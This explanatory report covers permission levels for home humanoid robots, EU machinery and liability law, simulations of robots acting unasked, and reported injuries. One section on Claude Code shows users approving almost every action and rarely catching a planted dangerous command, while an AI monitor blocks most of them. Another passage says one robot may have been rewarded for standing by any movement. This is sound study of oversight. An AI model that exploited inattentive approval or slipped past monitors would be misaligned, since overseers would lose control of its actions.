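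Owners should still be able to override some refusals. Scheutz also describes an elder-care robot whose forgetful owner tells it to wash clothes that have just come out of the washer. A second wash would waste water but wouldn't hurt anyone, and the owner may have spilled something on the clothes. The robot could mention that they look clean and then wash them if the owner insists. The argument for overruling owners is much stronger when an order could injure someone else.

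### Standards for robots that have to balance

Technical standards give makers an agreed way to design and test for safety. They are usually voluntary, though laws often refer to them. The main standard for home robots, ISO 13482 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers robots that provide services outside industry and medicine. The current edition dates from 2014. Its planned replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. The draft has requirements for physical contact between people and robots, and more information on functional safety, the reliability of the control systems that prevent injury.

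Existing standards don't suit two-legged robots well. Most are designed for robots that are fixed in place or stay stable without constant correction, according to a report on humanoids by the engineering association IEEE (2025).

ISO is drafting safety requirements for robots that need active control to stay upright, but they don't cover home use. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft in June 2026. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it refers to ISO 13482 for robots used elsewhere. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under a person's control, so it would not cover a humanoid that a remote operator steers throughout.

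Another project, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, would set common rules for industrial and service robots, including robots for users of any age or ability, but it was still a working draft in April 2026. The makers of the first walking home robots therefore have no finished ISO standard written specifically for household machines that can lose their balance.

### What European machinery law requires

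The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027 and comes close to requiring fixed limits by law. The manufacturer must set the limits of a machine's safety functions as part of its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. "Operators" includes people who install, adjust or clean a machine, so it would normally include the owner. The regulation also protects anyone in the danger zone, whether or not they agreed to be near the machine.

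An owner could still choose a tier under these rules. Letting a robot fold blankets unasked need not create a hazard, while removing the speed limit on its arms probably would. Several other requirements bear on a robot that learns and starts work by itself:

| Subject | What the regulation requires | What it could mean at home |
|---|---|---|
| Starting unasked | An automatic start must not lead to a hazardous situation | Standing rules and Own initiative are possible, but not for every chore |
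| Choosing tasks | A learning machine must stay within its "defined task and movement space" | The robot cannot add chores outside the task the maker defined |
| Announcing actions | Where relevant, the machine must tell operators what it will do and why | The owner learns the plan, but a guest may not |
| Learning after sale | The maker must assess foreseeable changes in behaviour, and correcting the machine must always be possible | The maker has to plan for bad habits the robot might learn |
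| Software updates | The machine must identify its safety software and keep a record of new versions for five years | Authorities can check which versions a robot has received |
| Moving around | Outside an enclosed zone, the machine must detect people, pets and obstacles where there is a risk | The robot has to notice the cat |

The "defined task" is hard to specify for a general-purpose robot. If the maker defines it as "housework", the requirement rules out very little. If the maker lists thirty chores, a robot on Own initiative can choose among them but can't add others.

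If self-learning software performs safety functions, such as detecting a person near the arm, that part of the robot must also go through one of the regulation's stricter assessment procedures.

The European Union has further rules for machines that move around by themselves. Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to receive alerts remotely and to stop the machine, start it or send it to a safe position. The machine must not work when this supervisory function is inactive. If the rule covered a home robot, the robot might have to stop cleaning an empty flat whenever it lost its connection to the supervisor. A machine driven remotely by a person must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if an expected signal doesn't arrive in time.

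A stop command must take priority over a start command. Emergency stops must work in every operating mode without creating additional risks, and separate rules for travelling require a machine to slow down and stop safely. A humanoid that went limp when someone pressed the emergency stop button would have trouble meeting these requirements. The regulation normally requires a machine to cut power to its motors once it has stopped, but allows an operational stop that leaves them powered if the machine monitors and maintains the stop. This might suit a robot that needs to stay balanced.

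Machines must also be stable enough not to fall over, which is difficult for a two-legged robot. If current technology cannot fully meet the regulation's safety objectives, the maker must get as close to them as possible.

It is unclear whether any of this will apply to home robots. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment, and it doesn't define "household appliance". A humanoid that folds towels and connects to Wi-Fi might count as one. If it did, a walking robot could be exempt from the machinery rule against falling over because it is used at home.

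### The AI Act's timetable

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest product requirements for "high-risk" systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed those requirements because standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI that is high-risk because of its use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is high-risk because it is part of certain regulated products.

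The same amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. A home robot sold in 2027 may therefore reach its buyer before the AI-specific requirements take effect. Until machinery standards for AI are ready, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* lets makers use standards written for the AI Act, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, points out that the protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

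The amendment also clarifies which AI counts as a "safety component". The first test is whether its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the second is whether its failure would endanger them. Software that detects a child near the robot's arm would meet the first test, while software that only suggests when to fold towels probably meets neither. A model that chooses and starts chores is harder to classify, because its purpose is convenience but a bad choice could hurt someone.

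### Who is liable when the owner chose a high tier

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on product liability applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to put it into national law, and many looked likely to be late. Less than four months before the deadline, a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress.

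Under the directive, an injured person must show that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the person shows that a defect is likely. They must presume one if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered, though the maker can rebut that presumption. A robot that broke a legal requirement on stopping could therefore be presumed defective, although the directive itself has no design rule for stop buttons.

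A manufacturer can still be liable for what a robot learns after it is sold. According to the recitals that explain the European Union's directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm this behaviour causes. The manufacturer also can't avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from software under its control or from the lack of a necessary safety update. A major update or continued learning can count as putting the product on the market again in modified form, so a robot sold before the December date might later come under the new law.

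Suppose an owner has set kitchen chores to Own initiative, and a defective robot turns round with a saucepan and hits someone. If it hits a guest, the owner's choice of tier doesn't reduce the maker's liability, because the directive doesn't allow a reduction for a third party's act. If it hits the owner, a court may reduce or reject the claim if the owner was partly to blame. If it hits the owner's child, the parent's choice probably doesn't reduce the child's claim, since the directive counts the fault of people the injured person is responsible for, and a child isn't responsible for a parent. But if the child gave the order and the robot injured the parent, the child's fault might reduce the parent's claim.

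The directive leaves national negligence law in place, so a guest might also sue an owner who let the robot carry hot pans through a crowded kitchen. If the robot wasn't defective, the owner might be the only one liable. But a maker can't escape liability for a defective robot by warning people about it or excluding liability in a contract. Under the directive, foreseeable use also includes lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children. Offering a dangerous setting that a tired parent might choose could therefore count against the maker, which gives the maker a good reason to leave it out.

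A lawyer writing on Mondaq finds no coherent US regulatory framework for home humanoids. Someone injured by one would rely on general product law, mainly by arguing that the design was unreasonably dangerous, that the robot had a manufacturing fault, or that the maker failed to warn people. These doctrines don't specify when a home robot may act unasked or how it must stop. If the robot keeps learning after it is sold, it is also harder to say which version of its software counts as the design. A failure-to-warn claim may be easier to bring, for instance if the maker didn't mention that the robot could topple or mistake a child for an adult.

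The lawyer says an owner who gave an ambiguous command might be among those liable, and expects makers to argue that users misused the robot or failed to supervise it. A maker could cite the owner's choice of Own initiative to support that argument, though it would be less persuasive from a company that had advertised help without being asked. Owners may not be able to rely on insurance, because many policies don't state whether they cover injuries caused by robots. A homeowner's policy might cover a visitor's injury but probably not a claim over what the robot recorded.

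### When a fixed limit blocks useful help

Disabled owners could lose the most from limits that nobody can change. A ban on pointed objects near faces would stop a feeding robot from bringing a fork to someone's mouth. Moving a person from a wheelchair to a bed takes enough force to cause an injury, and a robot light enough to fall harmlessly may not be able to do it. NEO's ban on handling hot things is a small inconvenience for an owner who can cook, but an owner who can't may have to wait for a carer.

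The argument from other people's consent is also weaker when the owner lives alone. A robot that refuses an adult's informed order solely for that adult's own good is paternalistic in the sense Ghosh and colleagues describe. Supporters of fixed limits can still argue that the owner doesn't understand the machine, but that is less convincing in the case of the man with quadriplegia who co-wrote the study of his feeding robot.

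A better design would allow different limits for specific kinds of help, after the maker has tested them. The Machinery Regulation allows makers to restrict some functions to certain categories of operator. When a machine has to work with a protective device switched off, the regulation generally requires reduced-risk conditions and a control that works only while someone holds it. A feeding mode could similarly allow a fork near the face of one registered user, at low speed and with little force. For someone who can't hold down a button, the control might be a steady gaze or a head movement, and the robot would back away when that signal stopped. The product liability directive also takes account of the specific needs of a product's intended users, so a court could judge a feeding robot by those needs.

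Makers may also set stricter limits than safety requires because they fear lawsuits. And they may be able to change a limit overnight through an update, even though the owner can't change it. Someone who relies on a robot to carry laundry upstairs could wake up to find it will now lift only half as much. Makers could reduce this problem by publishing the reasons for each limit, giving notice before tightening it except in an emergency, and letting disabled owners apply for a tested alternative.

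## Whether acting unasked saves more effort than asking

Fixed limits can make a robot safer, but the household still has to decide who starts the chores. People disagree about whether it is less work to have the robot ask first or act unasked. Somebody has to undo the mistakes a robot makes when it acts unasked, but asking first interrupts people and leaves them with part of the mental work of running a home.

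### The same home with and without the robot

Patel and Chernova offer a way to add up these costs. In their formalism, a resident has goals, such as eating breakfast, and each completed goal has a value. Each action the resident takes towards a goal has a cost, which can include effort, time and annoyance. A robot's worth is the difference it makes compared with the same home without it:

robot's worth = ΔV − ΔC

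ΔV is the value the robot adds and ΔC is the effort it adds, which is negative if it saves work. A robot that lays the table reduces the effort of a dinner that would have happened anyway. If it waters plants that everyone had forgotten, it adds value. It can also free people to do something better. In one of Patel and Chernova's examples, a busy person always makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns, but might cook a vegetable omelette if a robot made the toast and hash browns. A robot that puts the cereal bowl in the wrong cupboard adds effort, because the resident has to look for it.

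Patel and Chernova also define three levels of proactivity, according to what the robot has to work out:

| Level | Does it know the goal? | Does it know how the person will act? |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Yes | Yes |
| Collaborative | Yes | No |
| Unprompted | No | No |

Ask first and Own initiative both need the unprompted level, since a robot can't propose a chore without guessing that somebody wants it done. Asking first therefore doesn't make the guessing easier for the maker. But if the guess is wrong, the owner only has to answer a question under Ask first, whereas under Own initiative the owner may have to get something repaired.

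### Three simulated households

Researchers have often tested a robot's guesses by replaying recorded days and checking whether it predicts what the resident did next. Mistakes have no consequences in a replay because the recording doesn't change. If the robot puts a bowl in the wrong cupboard, the recorded resident still finds it in the right one.

Patel and Chernova built a simulation in which the resident reacts to what the robot does. It covers three households over several weeks, with routines based on crowdsourced descriptions of daily life. The robot only moves objects. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, stands in for the resident. When the robot makes a move the resident had not planned, the model decides whether to accept it, undo it or take the object where it is needed.

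The first tests measured two earlier methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, by F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the robot makes most of the moves the resident would have made and few others. On recorded data, SLaTe-PRO scored 0.634 and STREAK 0.677. Once the resident could react, their scores fell to 0.216 and 0.002.

Patel and Chernova's own method, GAP, uses a language model to group past moves by goal, such as a cereal breakfast. It then learns the usual steps for each goal and when the resident tends to pursue it. If the resident takes out a bowl at ten past eight, GAP can infer that breakfast has begun and fetch the milk. It can also prepare for goals that the resident hasn't started yet.

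The table gives each method's results with two kinds of simulated resident. The scripted resident never undoes a move and collects the object from wherever the robot left it. "Saved" means the actions the resident could skip minus the extra ones needed to undo the robot's moves. "Disturbed" means planned actions the resident had to do differently because of the robot. Both are percentages of the actions the resident would have taken alone.

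| Method | Saved, reacting resident | Disturbed, reacting resident | Saved, scripted resident | Disturbed, scripted resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% | 10.1% |
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% | 11.8% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% | 48.3% |
| Plain language model | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| Perfect foresight | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% | 8.8% |

The reacting resident had to take almost three times as many actions when the plain language model chose the robot's moves as when there was no robot. That model was GPT-4o mini, so a current one might do much better. A real person would probably also have switched the robot off on the first day.

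Even a robot that knew the future saved less than half of the reacting resident's actions. It could act only one step ahead, and people often make several moves in quick succession. GAP saved about 40% as many actions as that robot did.

Whether GAP's result is a real gain depends on how much trouble each disturbance causes. Patel and Chernova assume all ordinary actions take equal effort and report disturbances separately, because the effort of recovering from one varies. By their figures, GAP would stop being worthwhile with the reacting resident if each disturbance took more than about one and a half extra actions to put right (17.7 ÷ 11.7). Looking for a bowl in three cupboards could easily be that much work.

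The simulation may also understate the benefits, because the resident could not use the time saved for new goals, such as making an omelette. It leaves out scrubbing, folding and all other chores that involve more than moving objects.

### Why errors compound

A robot's mistake can make its next mistake more likely. If it leaves a bowl in a strange place, the kitchen no longer looks like the kitchens in its training data, so its next prediction is less reliable. A second misplaced object makes the kitchen differ even more from that data.

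In Patel and Chernova's model, the robot starts with an error rate of ε, and each mistake raises that rate by k. After (1 − ε)/k mistakes, the robot gets everything wrong. If it starts at 10% and each mistake adds one percentage point, it reaches 100% after 90 mistakes. At a constant 10%, those 90 mistakes would take about 900 actions, but because the rate keeps rising, they take only about 235 on average.

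This model is pessimistic because it assumes the robot never recovers. In a real home, a resident who puts the bowl back also returns the kitchen to a state the robot knows. But the robot may also learn from the mess. The simulated robots retrained every five days on all past data, including their own mistakes. Training them only on moves the resident had accepted reduced the net saving by 14.3 percentage points with the scripted resident. Patel and Chernova suspect that this filtering left the training data even less like the home the robot was working in.

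GAP holds up better partly because it reasons about goals. For example, if the robot leaves the bowl on the counter and the resident eats there, the goal of having breakfast is still met. GAP also learns which placements the resident tends to accept, and temporarily avoids repeating one that the resident has just rejected.

Asking first keeps one wrong guess from making the next less reliable. If a robot asks before moving a bowl and the owner says no, the bowl stays where it was, and the robot makes its next guess in a home it still recognises.

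### When to act and when to ask

The robots in the simulation couldn't ask questions, so the results don't show directly whether asking would have been better. A simple calculation can help. Let p be the chance that the owner wants the act, B the benefit if they do, H the cost of a wrong act and q the cost of a question. On average, the two choices are worth:

acting: pB − (1 − p)H

asking: pB − q

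The benefit is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. Acting beats asking when:

(1 − p)H < q

GAP's precision, the share of its moves that were right, can stand in for p. With the reacting resident, it was 0.62 for the resident's current goal and 0.53 for goals the resident had not started. If a question takes half a minute, which is only a guess, acting on a current goal saves time on average compared with asking, as long as a mistake wastes less than 0.5 ÷ 0.38, or about 1.3 minutes.

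| Chance the act is wanted | Source of the figure | Acting is better if a mistake costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | GAP, future goals | 1.1 minutes |
| 0.62 | GAP, current goals | 1.3 minutes |
| 0.80 | GAP, current goals, scripted resident | 2.5 minutes |
| 0.95 | Hypothetical | 10 minutes |
| 0.99 | Hypothetical | 50 minutes |

Suppose a robot with an accuracy of 0.62 finds ten things it could do each day. Asking about all of them takes five minutes of the owner's time. Acting on all of them produces about four mistakes, which take less time than asking if each can be fixed in one minute, but more if each needs two. Putting a cup back takes seconds, while finding a set of keys can take a quarter of an hour. A robot this accurate should therefore ask before moving the keys, even if it may move the cup without asking.

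The rule assumes that somebody answers at once. If nobody does, the chore waits, and the delay may cause a loss. If that loss is D, acting is better when (1 − p)H < q + pD. For an open freezer door, D could be the value of all the food inside, so the robot should close the door. For a basket of clean towels, D is close to zero.

The rule also requires an accurate estimate of p for each kind of act. An average of 0.62 could come from a robot that is right 95% of the time about breakfast and 30% of the time about a desk. Such a robot should act at breakfast and leave the desk alone unless somebody tells it otherwise. For that to work, its confidence must match its success rate, which the maker would have to check in real homes.

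Some harms, such as a broken heirloom or a burned hand, can't sensibly be measured in minutes and included in H, so the rule is useful only for mistakes that are mainly a nuisance.

The robot's third choice is to do nothing. Suppose hanging up a towel would save the owner 20 seconds. At p = 0.62, the expected benefit is about 12 seconds, so a half-minute question would take more time than the chore could save. Acting without asking is still worthwhile if a mistake wastes less than about 33 seconds of the owner's time. This is a good argument for acting unasked, because so much tidying consists of jobs this small.

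Supporters of asking first can reply that the robot should put its small proposals into one message, though somebody still has to read the list properly. If ten proposals share a half-minute question, each takes three seconds, and acting unasked on a current goal is better only when a mistake wastes less than about eight seconds.

### How people answer approval requests

So far, the calculation has assumed that the owner reads each question and catches every unwanted act. Experience with phones and computers suggests otherwise.

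Early Android phones listed an app's permissions just before installation, and the user could only accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported a survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25. In both, about 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. In the laboratory, 42% didn't know the list existed. Only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions meant.

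Three people in the laboratory study said they used to look at the permissions but had stopped. Another participant had worried about apps that tracked her location until she saw how many requested permission to do so. Felt and colleagues suggest that this may be warning fatigue, in which people stop noticing a warning because they see it so often, as about 90% of apps triggered one. The warnings still helped some people, since a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe cancelling an installation because of its permissions.

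More recent evidence comes from Claude Code, a program made by the AI company Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it used to ask before each action, much like a robot on Ask first. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

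An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

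If owners catch only a fraction c of the unwanted acts a robot proposes, asking prevents only that fraction of the harm. The rule then becomes:

(1 − p)cH < q

Suppose the robot is right 62% of the time (p = 0.62) and the owner catches 13.6% of its mistakes when asked (c = 0.136). If each question takes half a minute, acting unasked is better for any mistake that wastes less than about 9.7 minutes, up from 1.3 minutes when the owner catches every mistake. The limit rises because asking prevents fewer mistakes but still takes half a minute, not because acting is any safer. An owner who approves requests without reading them may spend only two seconds on each, which lowers the limit to about 39 seconds, but asking then provides very little protection.

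People seem to pay more attention to larger questions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be requests for a different approach, which are weak evidence that users are paying attention. Even so, a robot might get a more considered answer by proposing an evening's tidying as one plan than by asking about every cup.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off approvals or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with approvals off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the program run without any approvals in about 20% of them, and that this rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Part of this rise may be because people who distrust the program are less likely to keep using it.

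Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. The program stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This roughly matches the act-or-ask rule, though Anthropic cautions that the program may not be stopping at the right moments.

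In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on several plans so that a separate AI model checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. The model stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic published these figures to justify the change, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for presentation to explain.

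### From a coding agent to a robot with hands

The tendency to approve without thinking probably carries over to household robots, but perhaps not at the same rate. A programmer may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day, many of them in technical language. "Shall I put this jumper in the wash?" is easier to judge, and a robot might ask only ten questions a day. At that rate, a household would take five days to reach 50 requests, the point after which the testers caught almost nothing, and sleeping each night may restore some attention. Nobody appears to have measured this in homes.

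Mistakes are also easier to undo on a computer than in a home. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions AI agents take through its public service are irreversible. Its own model classified those actions, and nearly half of the activity is software engineering, where people routinely keep old versions of their files. A robot that breaks a vase can't undo the damage. Programmers who turn off approvals are therefore making a safer choice than an owner who does the same for a robot with access to every room.

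Programmers' habit of interrupting may carry over least to household robots. A programmer often sits in front of the screen while the program works and can stop it with a keystroke. An owner who has gone to work would have to watch a camera all day to catch the robot picking up the wrong papers, which would use up the time the robot was meant to save.

Automatic checking would also be harder, because whether picking up a sheet of paper does harm depends on what the paper is, whereas a command to delete a database looks dangerous in almost any setting. The safety layer that Zhu and colleagues tested can block some physical hazards, but it can't determine whether the owner still wants the paper.

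### The work that robots create

Robots cause work beyond answering their questions and fixing their mistakes. *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation* (Schneiders, Kanstrup and colleagues, 2021) studied 24 Danish households with robot vacuums, mops or lawnmowers. Three of the households had never owned a domestic robot and borrowed one for ten days.

People thought of vacuuming as one job until they had a robot, when it became three: adapting the home, preparing and maintaining the robot for each run, and the vacuuming itself, which was the only part the robot did. Owners picked up socks and cables, emptied dust containers and carried robots between floors. One bought longer legs for a sofa so the robot could get underneath. Others removed door thresholds, replaced grass with tiles or put up fences to keep a mower out of a lake. When one household forgot to clear the lawn, the mower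 destroyed a towel and broke down.

Because starting the robot was so easy, most households also cleaned far more often, which meant more preparation. Some went from mopping once a month to several times a week. Suppose vacuuming by hand took half an hour a week, and the robot runs every day after five minutes of picking things up. The owner now spends 35 minutes a week on floors. As Patel and Chernova would count it, the robot has added five minutes of work a week, and its worth depends on how much the household values a floor that is clean every day.

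The owners thought the robot was worth having, even when it needed a lot of help. One found vacuuming annoying but took satisfaction in cleaning a clogged robot and seeing it work again. Time spent is therefore an imperfect measure of effort, because people dislike some kinds of work much more than others.

But these owners were not typical. Schneiders and colleagues recruited partly through Facebook groups for robot owners, and 22 of the 27 people they interviewed were men. In most households, they spoke only to the person in charge of the robot. In 17 of the 20 households with more than one person, the same person always looked after the robot. In two, a partner who wanted the floor cleaned would call or text that person to start the robot, even though both had the app. The partners might have judged the trade-off differently.

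A robot with hands could pick up the socks, which would remove much of the daily preparation. But it is also more likely to guess wrong when deciding what to do with things on the floor. A parent of three in the study never ran the vacuum while out because it was hard to remember whether the floor was clear. If people distrust a humanoid in the same way, they will run it only when they are at home, whatever permission tier they have chosen.

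Schneiders and colleagues suggest that robots could announce when they plan to clean or mow, so people have time to prepare or cancel. A well-timed message might have saved the towel on the lawn, but somebody would still have had to pick it up.

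## How often home robots fail and what harm each tier allows

When a robot vacuum runs into a sock, its owner spends a minute tidying up. A robot with hands can do more serious harm, such as scalding someone, so before deciding what it may do on its own, its owner needs to know how often it goes wrong and who would notice in time. Developers have begun to publish success rates, but hardly anyone has measured harm in homes.

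### What robots can finish in an unfamiliar home

The best recent evidence on how often home robots fail comes from Figure's trials in September 2026, in which its humanoids completed 56% of tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes. Levi, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, reports 237 successes in 420 attempts. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), says the company rented the homes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

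A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task without a person stepping in for safety, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). In the living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with at most a minute per toy. It had three minutes to fold a towel with the four corners within an inch of each other. To make a bed, it had to bring the pillows and both corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed and leave the cover smooth. None of the toys, towels or bedding had appeared in the data used to train it on these tasks.

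Scoring whole tasks makes a robot look less reliable than it is. If it tidied living rooms at the overall success rate of 56%, and each of the 14 toys was equally difficult, it handled about 96% of the toys correctly (0.96¹⁴ ≈ 0.56). Most owners wouldn't mind one toy left on the rug, but someone who uses a walking frame could trip over it.

Figure also tested a version of the software that learned the same tasks without first training on Index, the company's collection of videos of people doing everyday things. It succeeded in about 9% of trials. Levi reports that more than 86,000 people contribute to Index each week through a phone app and wearable cameras. The collection is growing quickly, so the 56% result may soon be out of date. The trials used toys, towels and bedding, which are hard to break and unlikely to hurt anyone, so they provide little evidence about glasses or hot pans. According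 to Market Business News, Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved.

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, rated six household chores in February, before these trials:

| Chore | Rating | Results behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
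| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Worked in new homes, but often not at the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot had done the whole job |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | One robot poured water on leaves and the floor |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot had lifted the bag out of an indoor bin or closed it |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Robots had shown only separate steps |

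Figure's results strengthen the evidence for the top two rows but not for the others. Better hands may help with some of those other rows. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes NEO's new hands, which resist water, sense touch and control their force, but says the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

Success rates depend heavily on how much the objects vary. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success, while robots from Physical Intelligence averaged about 52% on a set of deliberately difficult tasks that included turning a key. Physical Intelligence's paper *π0.5* (2025) calls coping with new settings and objects the biggest challenge in robotics.

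Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability could find a large market at around $20,000. A robot could therefore sell well while failing at almost one chore in ten, which is acceptable if a failure means a badly folded towel but not if it means a burn.

### Failing a task and causing harm

A robot's success rate by itself is a poor measure of safety. Most scoring rules would count a perfectly made bed as a success even if the robot injured a cat under the duvet, and giving up on a towel is a failure that hurts no one.

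Figure counts both a badly folded towel and a safety intervention as failures, so its scoring doesn't separate poor work from danger. Showing that a robot rarely hurts people also takes far more trials than showing that it can usually make a bed. Even if none of the 420 trials had involved danger, by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 3/420, or about one dangerous error in 140 tasks.

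### Injuries at public shows

Most reported injuries from humanoids happened in front of an audience. A video that spread in June 2026 shows a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid weighing about 32 kg, kicking a small boy in the stomach during a martial-arts show in Xinjiang. The boy was not seriously hurt. According to a social media post reproduced by Enikos' *Βίντεο*, the show took place at Urumqi's botanical garden on 1 June, during family celebrations of International Children's Day.

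Reports differ on what caused the kick. Lim's *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (2026) says the boy leaned in close while the robot was doing a spinning kick, and describes such shows as programmed. Ta Nea's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026) alludes to remote control. Both could be right if someone used a controller to start a sequence that the robot then performed by itself. Enikos says nobody has established the cause.

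Prada (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". If they are right, a fault detector would not have helped, because the robot carried out its kick correctly. Nothing stopped the kick when a child moved into its path.

Two other G1 robots injured people earlier in the year. In March, according to Lim, one swung its arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi and injured a child. In February, one lost its balance in front of an audience and hit a man in the face, making him bleed. In a post reproduced by Ta Nea, one person blames the robot's attempt to get up, arguing that Unitree's training rewards it for standing again by whatever movement works. This is only one person's explanation, but even a robot that lands softly could hurt someone this way, because people tend to step towards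 something that has fallen over, and its legs may start thrashing as they reach it.

Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* describes two near misses reported in September. In China, a robot kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He dodged a second kick and was unhurt. In an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer pushed a robot, which then moved towards him and made kicking movements until staff stopped it. According to Adevărul, the recording doesn't show whether the robot's programming, its contact sensors or a remote operator caused the kicks.

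The machinery can also break. Lebanon24's *روبوت يستعرض مهاراته القتالية… فتُخلع ساقه أمام الجمهور!* (2026) reports that Unitree's H2-X fell after a sideways jump at a conference in Hangzhou in October 2026, a day after the robot's launch, and that its lower right leg came off at the joint.

Few home robots will perform spinning kicks. NEO weighs about as much as the G1 but has a soft body, and its maker sells it for chores. The shows are still relevant to permission because people had apparently decided what each robot would do and when, as in the bottom two tiers, and this did not protect a child who walked up to one.

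### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at Figure, has accused the company of neglecting such dangers. He sued in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, claiming that Figure fired him days after he raised concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls* reports Gruendel's main allegations against Figure. Gruendel says he warned that the company's robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also says he presented a safety plan to two prospective investors and that Figure "gutted" the plan in the month it closed a large funding round. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are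 falsehoods, which it will discredit in court.

"Skull-Cracking Force", a blog post about the case, quotes a June 2025 message in which Gruendel praised the company's "safety-forward approach". He was writing about the robot's battery, so the message doesn't contradict his claims about the strength of its limbs. No court is known to have ruled on those claims. If the gash is real, it shows that a malfunctioning robot can do serious damage, but not how often that happens.

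### Why there are so few figures from homes

None of these incidents happened in a private home, and nobody has published how many hours humanoids have spent in homes, so it isn't possible to calculate an injury rate. Videos are also a poor sample because spectators film a kick at a show, but there may be no recording of a robot putting drain cleaner within a toddler's reach.

Hospital records will be slow to fill the gap. The US government's National Electronic Injury Surveillance System collects reports from about 100 hospitals with emergency departments. If those hospitals see one in fifty of the country's emergency patients, and 10,000 home robots sent 100 people to hospital in a year, the system would record about two of them, which could look like bad luck. Makers would know much sooner because their robots can record what happened, but they would have to publish those records for others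 to know too.

### Whether AI planners notice household hazards

Without injury data, researchers have tested whether the AI models that might run a home robot can recognise danger. *HomeSafeBench* (2025), one of two such tests with nearly the same name, has a simulated robot move through a three-dimensional home and report the hazards it finds. Its 1,000 inspection tasks contain one to five hazards each, for a total of 3,000 hazards, covering fire, electric shock, falling objects, tripping and child safety. The robot sees only what is in front of it, so it can miss a hazard by not looking in the right place.

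*HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can detect unsafe robot actions in video. Its list of dangers was compiled with the help of a language model and the hospital injury reports. Its videos combine physical simulation with video generation, so they can show accidents that would be unsafe to stage. It lists six areas of the home: bedroom, bathroom, living room, dining room, study and balcony. The list omits the kitchen, where a household robot would encounter the most heat and knives.

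An unsupervised robot has to notice hazards that are present before it starts, such as a frayed cable, and hazards that arise while it works, such as a drip from the bucket it is carrying onto that cable.

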